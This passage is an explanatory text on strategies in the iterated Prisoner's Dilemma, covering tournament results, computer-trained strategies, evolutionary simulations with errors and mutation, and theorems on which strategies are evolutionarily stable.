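The other entries also suited tit for tat unusually well, as only about the bottom seventh of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues call it a mistake to generalise from this one tournament, which sampled a tiny part of the possible strategies. A 200-round match has about 10¹²⁰ possible histories, which allows about 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ deterministic strategies.

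### Errors and larger fields

When every move in the original tournament had a 1% chance of being reversed, the average cooperation rate fell from 0.75 to 0.65. At that rate, each player makes about one and a half errors in a match of average length. The winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than the average, and tit for tat cooperated in 70%. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

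Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but has ways to end a run of mutual or alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative. These additions made little difference against the cooperative field of 1980, but they were more useful when errors occurred. Knight and colleagues note that the test is a little unfair, because the original entrants would probably have prepared for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

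Adding Stewart and Plotkin's entrants to the original field hardly changed the overall level of cooperation, which stayed at about 0.73. Their generous zero-determinant strategy, ZDGTFT-2, came first with 2.834 points a round, followed by Borufsen's program with 2.825, generous tit for tat with 2.819 and tit for tat with 2.812. ZDGTFT-2 and generous tit for tat both forgive at random. The other zero-determinant strategies were spread throughout the ranking.

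Borufsen's program did best of the originals in the full field of 272, coming sixteenth with 2.735 points. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above it came from computer training. Omega tit for tat, one of the other four, is a deterministic program that breaks cycles of alternating defection. It rose from twelfth among the library's strategies to third once the Fortran programs joined them, so the order near the top still depended on which other programs entered.

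Some of the original programs did much better in the large field when moves could go wrong. With 1% errors, a program that had come 47th in 1980 finished fifth, and with 5% errors, the program originally ranked 36th finished third. Tit for tat came 70th with 1% errors and 69th with 5%.

### Strategies trained by computer

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the trained strategies. It describes their training and a tournament of 176 strategies, 53 of which use chance. Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm. In each of 500 generations, it kept the 10 of 40 candidates with the highest average scores against the library's strategies and replaced the others with altered and recombined versions.

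The researchers tried several ways of building a strategy. A lookup table has 64 entries, each giving a fixed move for one combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. A version they call Gambler holds probabilities instead of moves. A finite-state machine changes its internal state after each round by fixed rules, and a hidden Markov model does so at random. They also trained small neural networks, which turn a summary of the match so far into a fixed move.

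They ran the tournament 50,000 times with 200 rounds per match. Trained strategies took the top eleven places by median score. The table shows some of them and DBS (Desired Belief Strategy), the best human-designed strategy.

| Strategy | Uses chance | What it remembers | Points per round | Standard deviation | Best and worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | Opponent's first two moves, both players' last two | 2.955 | 0.010 | 1–8 |
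| Hidden Markov model | Yes | One of five states | 2.954 | 0.014 | 1–10 |
| Finite-state machine | No | One of sixteen states | 2.952 | 0.013 | 1–10 |
| Gambler | Yes | The same as the lookup table | 2.938 | 0.013 | 1–10 |
| Memory-one Gambler | Yes | The last round | 2.901 | 0.025 | 1–20 |
| DBS | No | The whole match | 2.857 | 0.009 | 9–16 |

With 50,000 repetitions, the standard error of the lookup table's average score is below 0.0001 points, so even its lead of 0.001 over the hidden Markov model is real. Five repetitions would be too few to detect a lead that small. If the two strategies' scores vary independently, it takes about 1,200 tournaments before a lead of 0.001 is twice its standard error. More repetitions don't make a single tournament easier to predict. The lead is only about a seventeenth of the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, so either strategy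 is almost equally likely to finish ahead in any one tournament.

Tit for tat did not win any of the 50,000 tournaments. Like tit for tat, the best strategies were nice and quick to retaliate, but they also took advantage of weak opponents.

With a 5% chance of error, DBS, a strategy designed for games with errors, won about three quarters of the tournaments. It analyses how the opponent responds during the match. It did not win at an error rate of 1%, and it took six times as long to run as the finite-state machine that the researchers had trained with errors. Two of the top fifteen strategies used chance at the 5% error rate, compared with four without errors.

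### Randomising or remembering more

In Harper and colleagues' results, chance helped a strategy that could see only the last round but not one with a longer memory. Training a deterministic table that could see only the last round produced the strategy known as grim, which did not reach the top fifteen and so scored no more than about 2.84. Allowing probabilities produced the vector (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which forgives about half of the defections it meets while it is cooperating, and it scored 2.90. With a longer memory, the deterministic lookup table beat the probabilistic Gambler, and 52 of the Gambler's 64 probabilities were 0 or 1 after training.

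Every deterministic table is also a possible Gambler, so the best Gambler must score at least as much as the best deterministic table. The trained Gambler's lower score therefore does not mean that chance does harm. The researchers trained it with a different search method, called a particle swarm, which evidently did not find the best Gambler.

Against a fixed field, a player that remembers the whole match does not need chance to get its best expected score. Each history occurs at most once in a match, so the player's expected score changes linearly with its probability of cooperating after that history. Either 0 or 1 therefore does at least as well as any probability in between. Changing one probability at a time can turn any strategy into a deterministic one without lowering its expected score.

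A player with a one-round memory uses the same probability many times in a match, so its score usually follows a curve as that probability changes, and the curve can peak at a probability between 0 and 1. The argument also leaves out the match against a copy, because changing the strategy changes that opponent too. Chance can help in that match, as it did when two copies needed it to start taking turns.

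Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper published a larger study in 2024. They drew 11,400 random combinations of entrants and settings, each with 3 to 195 strategies, up to 200 rounds per match and 10 to 100 repetitions. They ran four tournaments with every combination (one standard, one with errors, one with random endings and one with both), for a total of 45,600. Their main analysis of errors and random endings included only tournaments in which the probability of each was at most 0.1.

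Ranks run in even steps from 0 for a tournament's winner to 1 for the last-place strategy, so that tournaments of different sizes can be compared. The correlation between using chance and rank was 0.006 in standard tournaments and no larger than 0.01 in the others. For memory, measured as the share of the match that a strategy takes into account, the correlation was −0.098 in standard tournaments and −0.080 in those with errors, so strategies with more memory ranked slightly better. In a regression that also included cooperation rates, remembering the whole match instead of nothing was associated with ranking about one place higher in a hundred.

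Neither label is a good guide to how well a strategy is designed. Random, Joss, generous tit for tat and the trained hidden Markov model are all classed as using chance, and a program that counts every defection has a full memory whether or not it uses the count well. The near-zero correlation is therefore not evidence that chance is useless.

An earlier version of the study reports that the number of repetitions had no significant effect on success. This is true but uninformative, because every tournament has a first and a last place however often it is repeated, so a setting that is the same for all entrants can't be correlated with their ranks.

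In standard tournaments, strategies ranked better if they kept cooperating after mutual cooperation and worse if they cooperated after mutual defection. Most winners cooperated about as often as the average entrant. Glynatsi and colleagues think this may explain tit for tat's early success, because a player that copies its opponents cooperates about as often as they do. No strategy did well in every type of tournament. Being more forgiving helped in tournaments with errors, while being less forgiving helped in short matches.

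The winners typically cooperated about half the time after a round in which only the opponent had defected. Both probabilistic and deterministic rules can produce this rate. In one tournament that the paper uses as an example, the memory-one Gambler, which drew a random number each time, cooperated after 51% of such rounds. Two deterministic strategies, the lookup table and winner12, cooperated after 48% and 44%. They looked further back than the Gambler and always made the same choice after the same history of moves.

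The two kinds of forgiveness have the same average but can go to different opponents. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology suggest that longer memory is valuable when opponents have exploitable patterns. They give the same reason for why most zero-determinant strategies, which treat every opponent alike, rank low. A player needs more than one round of memory to exploit weak opponents and still return to cooperation with strong ones.

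## Which strategies survive when scores decide who reproduces

A round robin gives every entrant the same weight, however badly it plays. In an evolutionary competition like Mathieu and Delahaye's, strategies that score well become more common, so the mix of opponents changes from one generation to the next. Each strategy reproduces in proportion to its score, so one that scores 2% above the population average grows by 2%. The rule involves no chance, so anyone with the table of pairwise scores can work out every later generation.

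In the first four-entrant round robin above, always defect scored 2,004 points and tit for tat scored 1,999. Suppose each strategy starts with a quarter of a large population and matches again last 200 rounds.

| Generation | Always defect | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 28.4% | 24.2% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 15.7% | 42.7% | 26.1% | 15.5% |
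| 20 | 1.3% | 54.3% | 29.2% | 15.2% |

Always defect earns 1,000 points from each unconditional cooperator, who earns nothing in return. As unconditional cooperators become rarer, always defect loses its best source of points. It outscores tit for tat only while unconditional cooperators are at least about as common as tit-for-tat players, which is true only at the start. It still scores above the population average for three generations, then declines.

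Once the defectors are gone, the other three strategies all earn 600 points a match, so their shares settle at about 55%, 30% and 15%. The unconditional cooperators survive only because no defectors are left to exploit them. In a finite population, chance could still make them more common than tit for tat, and defectors could then spread again.

### Axelrod's ecological simulation

Axelrod applied this rule to the 63 programs of his second tournament, using the scores from that tournament. He called the simulation ecological because the programs' shares changed but no new programs appeared. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he reports that the eleven lowest-ranked programs had fallen to half their original share by the fifth generation. By the fiftieth, the programs in the bottom third had almost disappeared.

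Paul Harrington's program shows why a program that scores well in a tournament may not keep succeeding. It grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. When those died out, it declined too, and it was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit for tat kept its lead throughout and was still the fastest-growing program at the end.

This is good evidence against exploitation, but weaker evidence for tit for tat's first place. Every generation used the same scores, so any luck in the original matches, including Champion's unexplained high score, carried over into all 1,000 generations. The simulation also had no errors in play, and it could not show the effect of introducing a new strategy.

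### A hundred reactive strategies

Nowak and Sigmund added errors and chance in a simulation published in *Nature* in 1992. They used about 100 reactive strategies with probabilities chosen at random. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, which is based on interviews with both of them, generous strategies always won the first runs. Nowak then found that his random number generator produced tit for tat and some other strategies too often. With a correct generator, always defect took over every time. Cooperation returned only when they deliberately added tit for tat, and making it 1% of the starting population was enough.

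In the runs with tit for tat, always defect dominated for about 100 generations while tit for tat barely survived. When the defectors had few players left to exploit, tit for tat grew rapidly. It then gave way to generous tit for tat, which was firmly established by about generation 300.

Always defect does well at first because, as in a complete class, the starting strategies cooperate with it about half the time. This gives it about 3 points a round, while always cooperate earns about 1.5.

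The later stages follow from the scores of three strategies. The next table gives each row strategy's long-run points per round with a 1% error rate. Generous tit for tat forgives a third of defections, the most it can safely forgive at these payoffs.

| | Always defect | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.36 |
| Tit for tat | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.97 |
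| Generous tit for tat | 0.69 | 2.92 | 2.97 |

Against defectors, tit for tat earns only 0.01 less than defectors earn from each other. Against itself, it earns more than twice what they earn from each other. In a mixture of just these two strategies, it therefore grows once its share passes about 0.8%. Generous tit for tat loses much more to defectors and would need a share of about 36%, which explains why generous strategies could not displace always defect by themselves. The full simulation had many more strategies, so its exact thresholds would differ.

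Once tit for tat is common, generous tit for tat earns 2.92 against it, while tit for tat earns 2.25 against a copy of itself. When generous tit for tat has taken over, a defector earns only 2.36 and cannot return. Sigmund told Discover that it is "good to have police but not to be police". He did not expect the generous stage to last in nature, where new strategies with longer memories could appear.

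In their earlier paper, Nowak and Sigmund found that some sets of reactive strategies settle into a lasting mixture, some have several possible outcomes that depend on each strategy's starting share of the population, and others cycle endlessly.

### Win-stay, lose-shift and the value of a small doubt

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) let players respond to their own last move as well as their opponent's. They simulated mixed populations of probabilistic strategies with selection and mutation, so new strategies kept arriving. Win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful. They credited this to two advantages over tit for tat: it corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators.

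The second advantage protects a population over time. When errors are possible, players who always cooperate earn more against tit-for-tat players than tit-for-tat players earn against each other, so cooperators can spread, and defectors can then spread too. Against win-stay, lose-shift, players who always cooperate earn only 1.5 points a round and cannot spread.

At the usual payoffs, though, win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to always defect. Without errors, a defector averages 3 points a round against it, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation. With a small error rate ε, the formulas of Imhof and colleagues give the defector 3 − 1.5ε points a round, more than the 3 − 5ε that two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other, so always defect can invade.

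A probability solves this. Suppose the player uses the vector (1, 0, 0, x), which cooperates after mutual defection with probability x instead of always. Against a constant defector, it never cooperates twice in a row, and after each of its own defections it cooperates with probability x. It therefore cooperates in a share x/(1 + x) of rounds, and the defector averages

1 + 4x/(1 + x),

which is below 3 whenever x is below 1. The price is slower recovery from mistakes, because both players must happen to cooperate in the same round to get out of mutual defection.

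| x | Always defect earns against it | Points lost per round against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (win-stay, lose-shift) | 3.00 | 5ε |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 6.2ε |
| 2/3 | 2.60 | 11ε |
| 1/2 | 2.33 | 19ε |

With a 1% error rate, x = 0.9 is enough, since two such players average about 2.94 points while a defector among them averages about 2.88. Later researchers often count these variants as the same strategy. For example, *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* classes (1, 0, 0, x) as win-stay, lose-shift when x is at least 2/3.

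### Small populations and the role of tit for tat

In the simulations so far, each strategy's share of the population changed smoothly. In a real population of limited size, a strategy can also spread by luck. Biologists often model this with the Moran process, in which players reproduce one at a time. Knight, Harper and colleagues simulated small populations this way. With a small mutation rate, an offspring occasionally has a different strategy from its parent.

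Imhof and colleagues used this process to compare small sets of strategies when players sometimes make errors. In their game, a cooperator gives up some payoff to raise the other player's payoff by a larger amount. They calculated which strategy a large population would use nearly all the time if mutations were very rare.

- With only always defect and tit for tat, the population settles on tit for tat.
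- If always cooperate is added, the population settles on always defect, because cooperators replace tit for tat and defectors then replace them.
- With always defect, always cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift, the population settles on win-stay, lose-shift if the benefit is more than 3 times the cost and selection is weak enough. With strong selection, the benefit must be about 3.6 times the cost.
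- With all four strategies, win-stay, lose-shift needs a benefit of only twice the cost.

Tit for tat almost disappears in the last case, but it lowers the threshold because it can easily displace defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift can then take over. Without tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift has to displace the defectors itself, so it must score more than always defect in an evenly mixed population, which requires a benefit of three times the cost. With tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift only needs to earn more against its own copies than a defector earns against it.

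For other payoffs, the last condition becomes R > (T + P)/2. The usual payoffs give 3 on both sides, so the theorem does not apply to them.

These results cover deterministic strategies. Imhof and colleagues could not prove equivalent results when generous tit for tat was among the competing strategies, so they calculated its long-run share numerically for a population of 10,000. In the table, generous tit for tat forgives a tenth of defections.

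| Benefit ÷ cost | Without generous tit for tat: always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | With it: always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Generous tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 0.8% | 35.9% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| 2.0 | 92.0% | 6.1% | 30.3% | 2.0% | 67.4% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 96.5% | 3.4% | 94.5% | 2.1% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The probabilistic strategy matters only where win-stay, lose-shift fails, and its success also depends on how much it forgives. At a ratio of 1.5, raising its forgiveness from a tenth to a third cuts its share from 63.3% to 3.8% and leaves defectors with 94.8%. A third is the highest level of forgiveness that is safe from exploitation at that ratio, so a safe strategy can still do badly in a population that keeps returning to defection.

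### Deterministic and probabilistic strategies compared

Imhof and colleagues chose their strategies by hand, whereas Baek and colleagues compared whole classes, reactive and memory-one, each in a deterministic and a probabilistic version. They used the Moran process with 100 players and a 1% error rate, and set the benefit of cooperation to 1, so the cost lies between 0 and 1. New strategies appeared so rarely that each one took over or died out before the next arrived. A strategy's share is therefore the fraction of time that everyone uses it.

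They calculated the shares exactly for the deterministic classes. For the probabilistic classes, they used a grid of probabilities and also a simulation in which random challengers repeatedly tried to take over the population. The simulation for the reactive case used five million challengers.

There are only four deterministic reactive strategies, and always defect is the most common of them at every cost of cooperation. In one example, it held the population 61.9% of the time. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance. Players who always cooperate then replace the tit-for-tat players, and defectors replace the cooperators.

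Probabilistic responses increase cooperation when its cost is low, because they allow generous strategies, which resist defectors for a long time. These strategies are vulnerable because players who forgive too much can spread among them by chance. As the cost rises, strategies can safely forgive less. At high costs, the deterministic class cooperates slightly more than the probabilistic one, because tit for tat makes up a quarter of it and appears quickly whenever defectors dominate. A strategy drawn at random from the whole square of probabilities is seldom close enough to tit for tat.

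Win-stay, lose-shift is one of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. Under moderate selection, when the cost of cooperation was low, it was the population's strategy 26.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for always defect. At a higher cost, the figures were 7.8% for win-stay, lose-shift and 26.6% for always defect. Under strong selection with a low cost, win-stay, lose-shift was the population's strategy almost all the time.

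The change comes near a cost of 1/2, where a defector earns as much against win-stay, lose-shift players as those players earn against each other. The benefit is then twice the cost, and the usual payoffs produce the same tie. The next table shows which strategy selection favours most at each cost when selection is very weak.

| Class | Low cost | Intermediate cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
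| Deterministic reactive | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| Probabilistic reactive | Generous strategy, below 0.25 | Cooperates only after defection, and rarely, 0.25–0.4 | Always defect, above 0.4 |
| Deterministic memory-one | Win-stay, lose-shift, below 0.46 | – | Always defect, above 0.46 |
| Probabilistic memory-one | Variant of win-stay, lose-shift, below about 0.45 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Always defect |

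Allowing probabilistic responses therefore hardly widened the range of costs in which win-stay, lose-shift succeeds. At low costs, the probabilistic memory-one class even cooperated less than the deterministic one, for two reasons. First, some probabilistic challengers are nearly identical to win-stay, lose-shift and do only slightly worse, so they can take over by luck, whereas every deterministic challenger is quite different and does clearly worse. Some of these near-identical challengers are also easier for defectors to invade. Second, populations often used approximate versions of win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, x) with x below 1, which recover from mistakes more slowly.

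A lower x protects a group against outside defectors, but selection within the group also gradually removes this protection. Baek and colleagues point out that a player with a slightly higher x recovers faster and can take over. Each such takeover raises the defectors' score.

At higher costs, probabilistic responses can increase cooperation, depending on which new strategies appear. The researchers first drew each probability evenly between 0 and 1, which mostly produces strategies with middling values that cannot last. When they instead drew values mostly near 0 and 1, cooperation rose only slightly with a 1% error rate but much more with a 0.01% error rate, especially at intermediate costs. The successful strategies nearly always continued mutual cooperation and nearly always defected otherwise, with a small chance of cooperating after mutual defection. That chance was small enough that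 defectors gained little from it, but larger than the chance of breaking off cooperation, so two such players still cooperated much of the time.

The strange success of (0, 1, 0, 0) also depends on which challengers appear. This strategy cooperates only after being exploited. When two copies play each other, an error can start a long run in which one cooperates and the other defects, and these runs earn them a little. Always defect would do better against it and could replace it, but a random draw from the probabilistic class almost never produces exactly that strategy. Nearly every strategy drawn cooperates at least occasionally after each outcome, and (0, 1, 0, 0) behaves like a defector against such strategies.

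### When mutation is common

Rare mutations keep the population nearly uniform. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, allowed frequent mutations in a population of 1,024 players on a 32 × 32 grid, with the usual payoffs. In each of 500,000 updates, every player played one round with each of its eight neighbours, and then offspring of other players replaced about 1% of the population, so two neighbours played about 50 rounds together on average. Each player had five genes, one for the probability of cooperating in the first round and four for the memory-one vector, all starting at ½. A mutation replaced a gene with a random value.

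The researchers traced the ancestors of a random final player in each of 80 runs and averaged their strategies. The table gives the average probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. In the mixed populations, offspring could come from anywhere on the grid instead of only from neighbours.

| Population and mutation rate per gene | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local offspring, 1% | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
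| Mixed, 1% | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Local offspring, 5% | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Mixed, 5% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At a mutation rate of 1%, players mostly cooperated, and at 5% they mostly defected. The shift to defection came at about 2.5% with local offspring and about 1.5% in the mixed population. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain that frequent mutation makes opponents harder to predict, and cooperation benefits players only if they can rely on how others will respond. When players could remember two rounds instead of one, cooperation survived at higher mutation rates.

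None of the 32 deterministic strategies ever appeared among these ancestors. Their absence is weak evidence of how good they are, because each gene could take 32,768 values and a random draw would almost never make all five genes exactly 0 or 1. With genes restricted to 0 and 1, cooperation survived mutation rates up to nearly 10%. Part of this gain arises because half of all mutations then leave the gene unchanged, but the result does not suggest that cooperation requires fine-tuned probabilities.

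*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that intermediate mutation rates produce high levels of cooperation even when the benefit is barely larger than the cost. This held for probabilistic reactive strategies, probabilistic memory-one strategies and deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory. With rare mutation, win-stay, lose-shift needs a benefit of at least twice the cost, and reactive strategies need even more. Nowak's simulations from 2026 also used frequent mutation and reached the highest possible payoff. The 2010 study also found cooperation at a 1% mutation rate, so these studies do not flatly contradict it, but they show that a threshold calculated for rare mutations may not apply to a varied population.

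### Is any strategy stable?

A simulation can test a strategy only against the challengers that appear in it. Theorists ask whether any strategy, once a whole population uses it, could resist every possible challenger. The answer depends on how they define stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* states the definitions using V(i, j), the total payoff of strategy i against strategy j.

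- Axelrod's collective stability requires V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) for every j, so no newcomer may do better against the residents than they do against each other.
- John Maynard Smith's definition also deals with ties. If V(i, i) = V(j, i), the resident must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against its own copy, so V(i, j) > V(j, j).
- Boyd and Lorberbaum's definition allows for other strategies in the population. If the newcomer ties with the resident, the resident must do at least as well as the newcomer against every third strategy k, so V(i, k) ≥ V(j, k).

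At the usual payoffs, tit for tat meets Axelrod's condition if the chance w of another round is at least 2/3. It fails the last condition because a newcomer can gain on it when a third strategy is present. This happens at w = 0.9 when tit for tat is the resident, tit for two tats is the newcomer, and the third strategy is suspicious tit for tat, which opens with defection. Without errors, tit for tat and tit for two tats always cooperate with each other and with their own copies, for an expected 30 points. Against suspicious tit for tat, tit for tat earns only 23.7 points because the two players alternate defections until the game ends. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection and earns 27. As long as some suspicious players remain, tit for two tats grows at tit for tat's expense.

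Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that every deterministic strategy has this problem when matches are likely enough to continue and players make no errors. Most of a strategy's rules are never used when two copies meet, so a newcomer can change an unused rule without scoring any worse against the residents. If a third strategy creates the situation that rule covers, and rewards the newcomer's response more than the residents' response, the newcomer gains an advantage.

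Farrell and Ware (1989), in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, extended the result to finite mixtures of deterministic strategies. In such a mixture, different players may follow different fixed rules, or a player may choose a fixed rule by chance before the match. In 1994, Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that choose at random during the match, again for long matches without errors, and concluded that no strategy of any kind is evolutionarily stable.

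Random choice removes the unused rules that make deterministic strategies vulnerable, but it does not prevent invasion because it creates new ties. If a strategy does well by randomising in some situation, both moves must score equally against the residents, since otherwise always making the better move would beat randomising. A newcomer that always makes one of the two moves in that situation therefore ties with the residents, and a third strategy that rewards that move can give the newcomer the higher score.

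*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a deterministic strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes eventually produce every situation, so every part of the strategy gets used, and a new strategy that differs in any part loses points.

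Always defect meets this condition because defecting is the best reply to constant defection, whatever has happened before. Tit for tat fails it because, after the other player defects by mistake, it retaliates and the two players then take turns defecting. When w is above 2/3, this earns less than forgiving the mistake. A contrite version of tit for tat avoids this problem, and Boyd found that such a strategy can be stable.

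According to Imhof and colleagues, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used a related definition of stability in 1990 and found that win-stay, lose-shift is stable among strategies of finite complexity when errors are possible, while tit for tat is unstable. Since very different strategies can be stable, stability alone does not predict which one a population will reach.

*The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997) concludes that Axelrod was wrong about part of his evolutionary argument but right that strategies combining conditional cooperation with retaliation have an advantage. The advantage it defends is in how easily a population can reach and keep an equilibrium, which is a weaker claim than that no other strategy can ever invade.

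### Stable against almost every challenger

*Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas* defines stability against random challengers. Everyone in the population starts with the same memory-one strategy, called the resident. A challenger drawn at random from all probabilistic memory-one strategies either replaces the resident or disappears. The resident is stable if the chance of drawing a challenger that can replace it is zero, even if such challengers exist.

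A stricter definition, under which every alternative must earn less against a strategy than the strategy earns against its own copy, would exclude too many strategies, including generous tit for tat (1, ¼, 1, ¼). If cooperating costs half as much as the benefit it gives, no opponent can earn more against generous tit for tat than it earns against its own copy, but always cooperate earns exactly as much.

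Whether such a process leads to cooperation depends on how it compares the resident with the challenger. The comparison can use four scores: each strategy's score against its own copy and against the other. Suppose that swapping the roles of resident and challenger never changes which strategy wins, and that a higher score against its own copy always helps a strategy. Then every stable resident earns the highest average payoff that two copies of any strategy can earn against each other, whatever the payoffs of the game.

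The proof uses challengers very close to tit for tat. Such a challenger scores almost the same as any opponent it meets, so the contest between resident and challenger depends only on how each scores against its own copies. If mutual cooperation scores best, the proof uses the vector (1 − ε², ε, 1 − ε, ε) with a tiny ε. Two such players break off mutual cooperation far less often than they restore it, so they score almost R. Any resident that scores less against its own copy will eventually lose to a strategy of this kind. Exact tit for tat would not work, because its long-run score against its own copy depends on the opening moves.

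The usual test for invasion treats the two strategies unequally, since it checks only whether the challenger earns more against the resident than the resident earns against a copy of itself. In simulations, processes closer to equal treatment than this test still favoured the maximum payoff.
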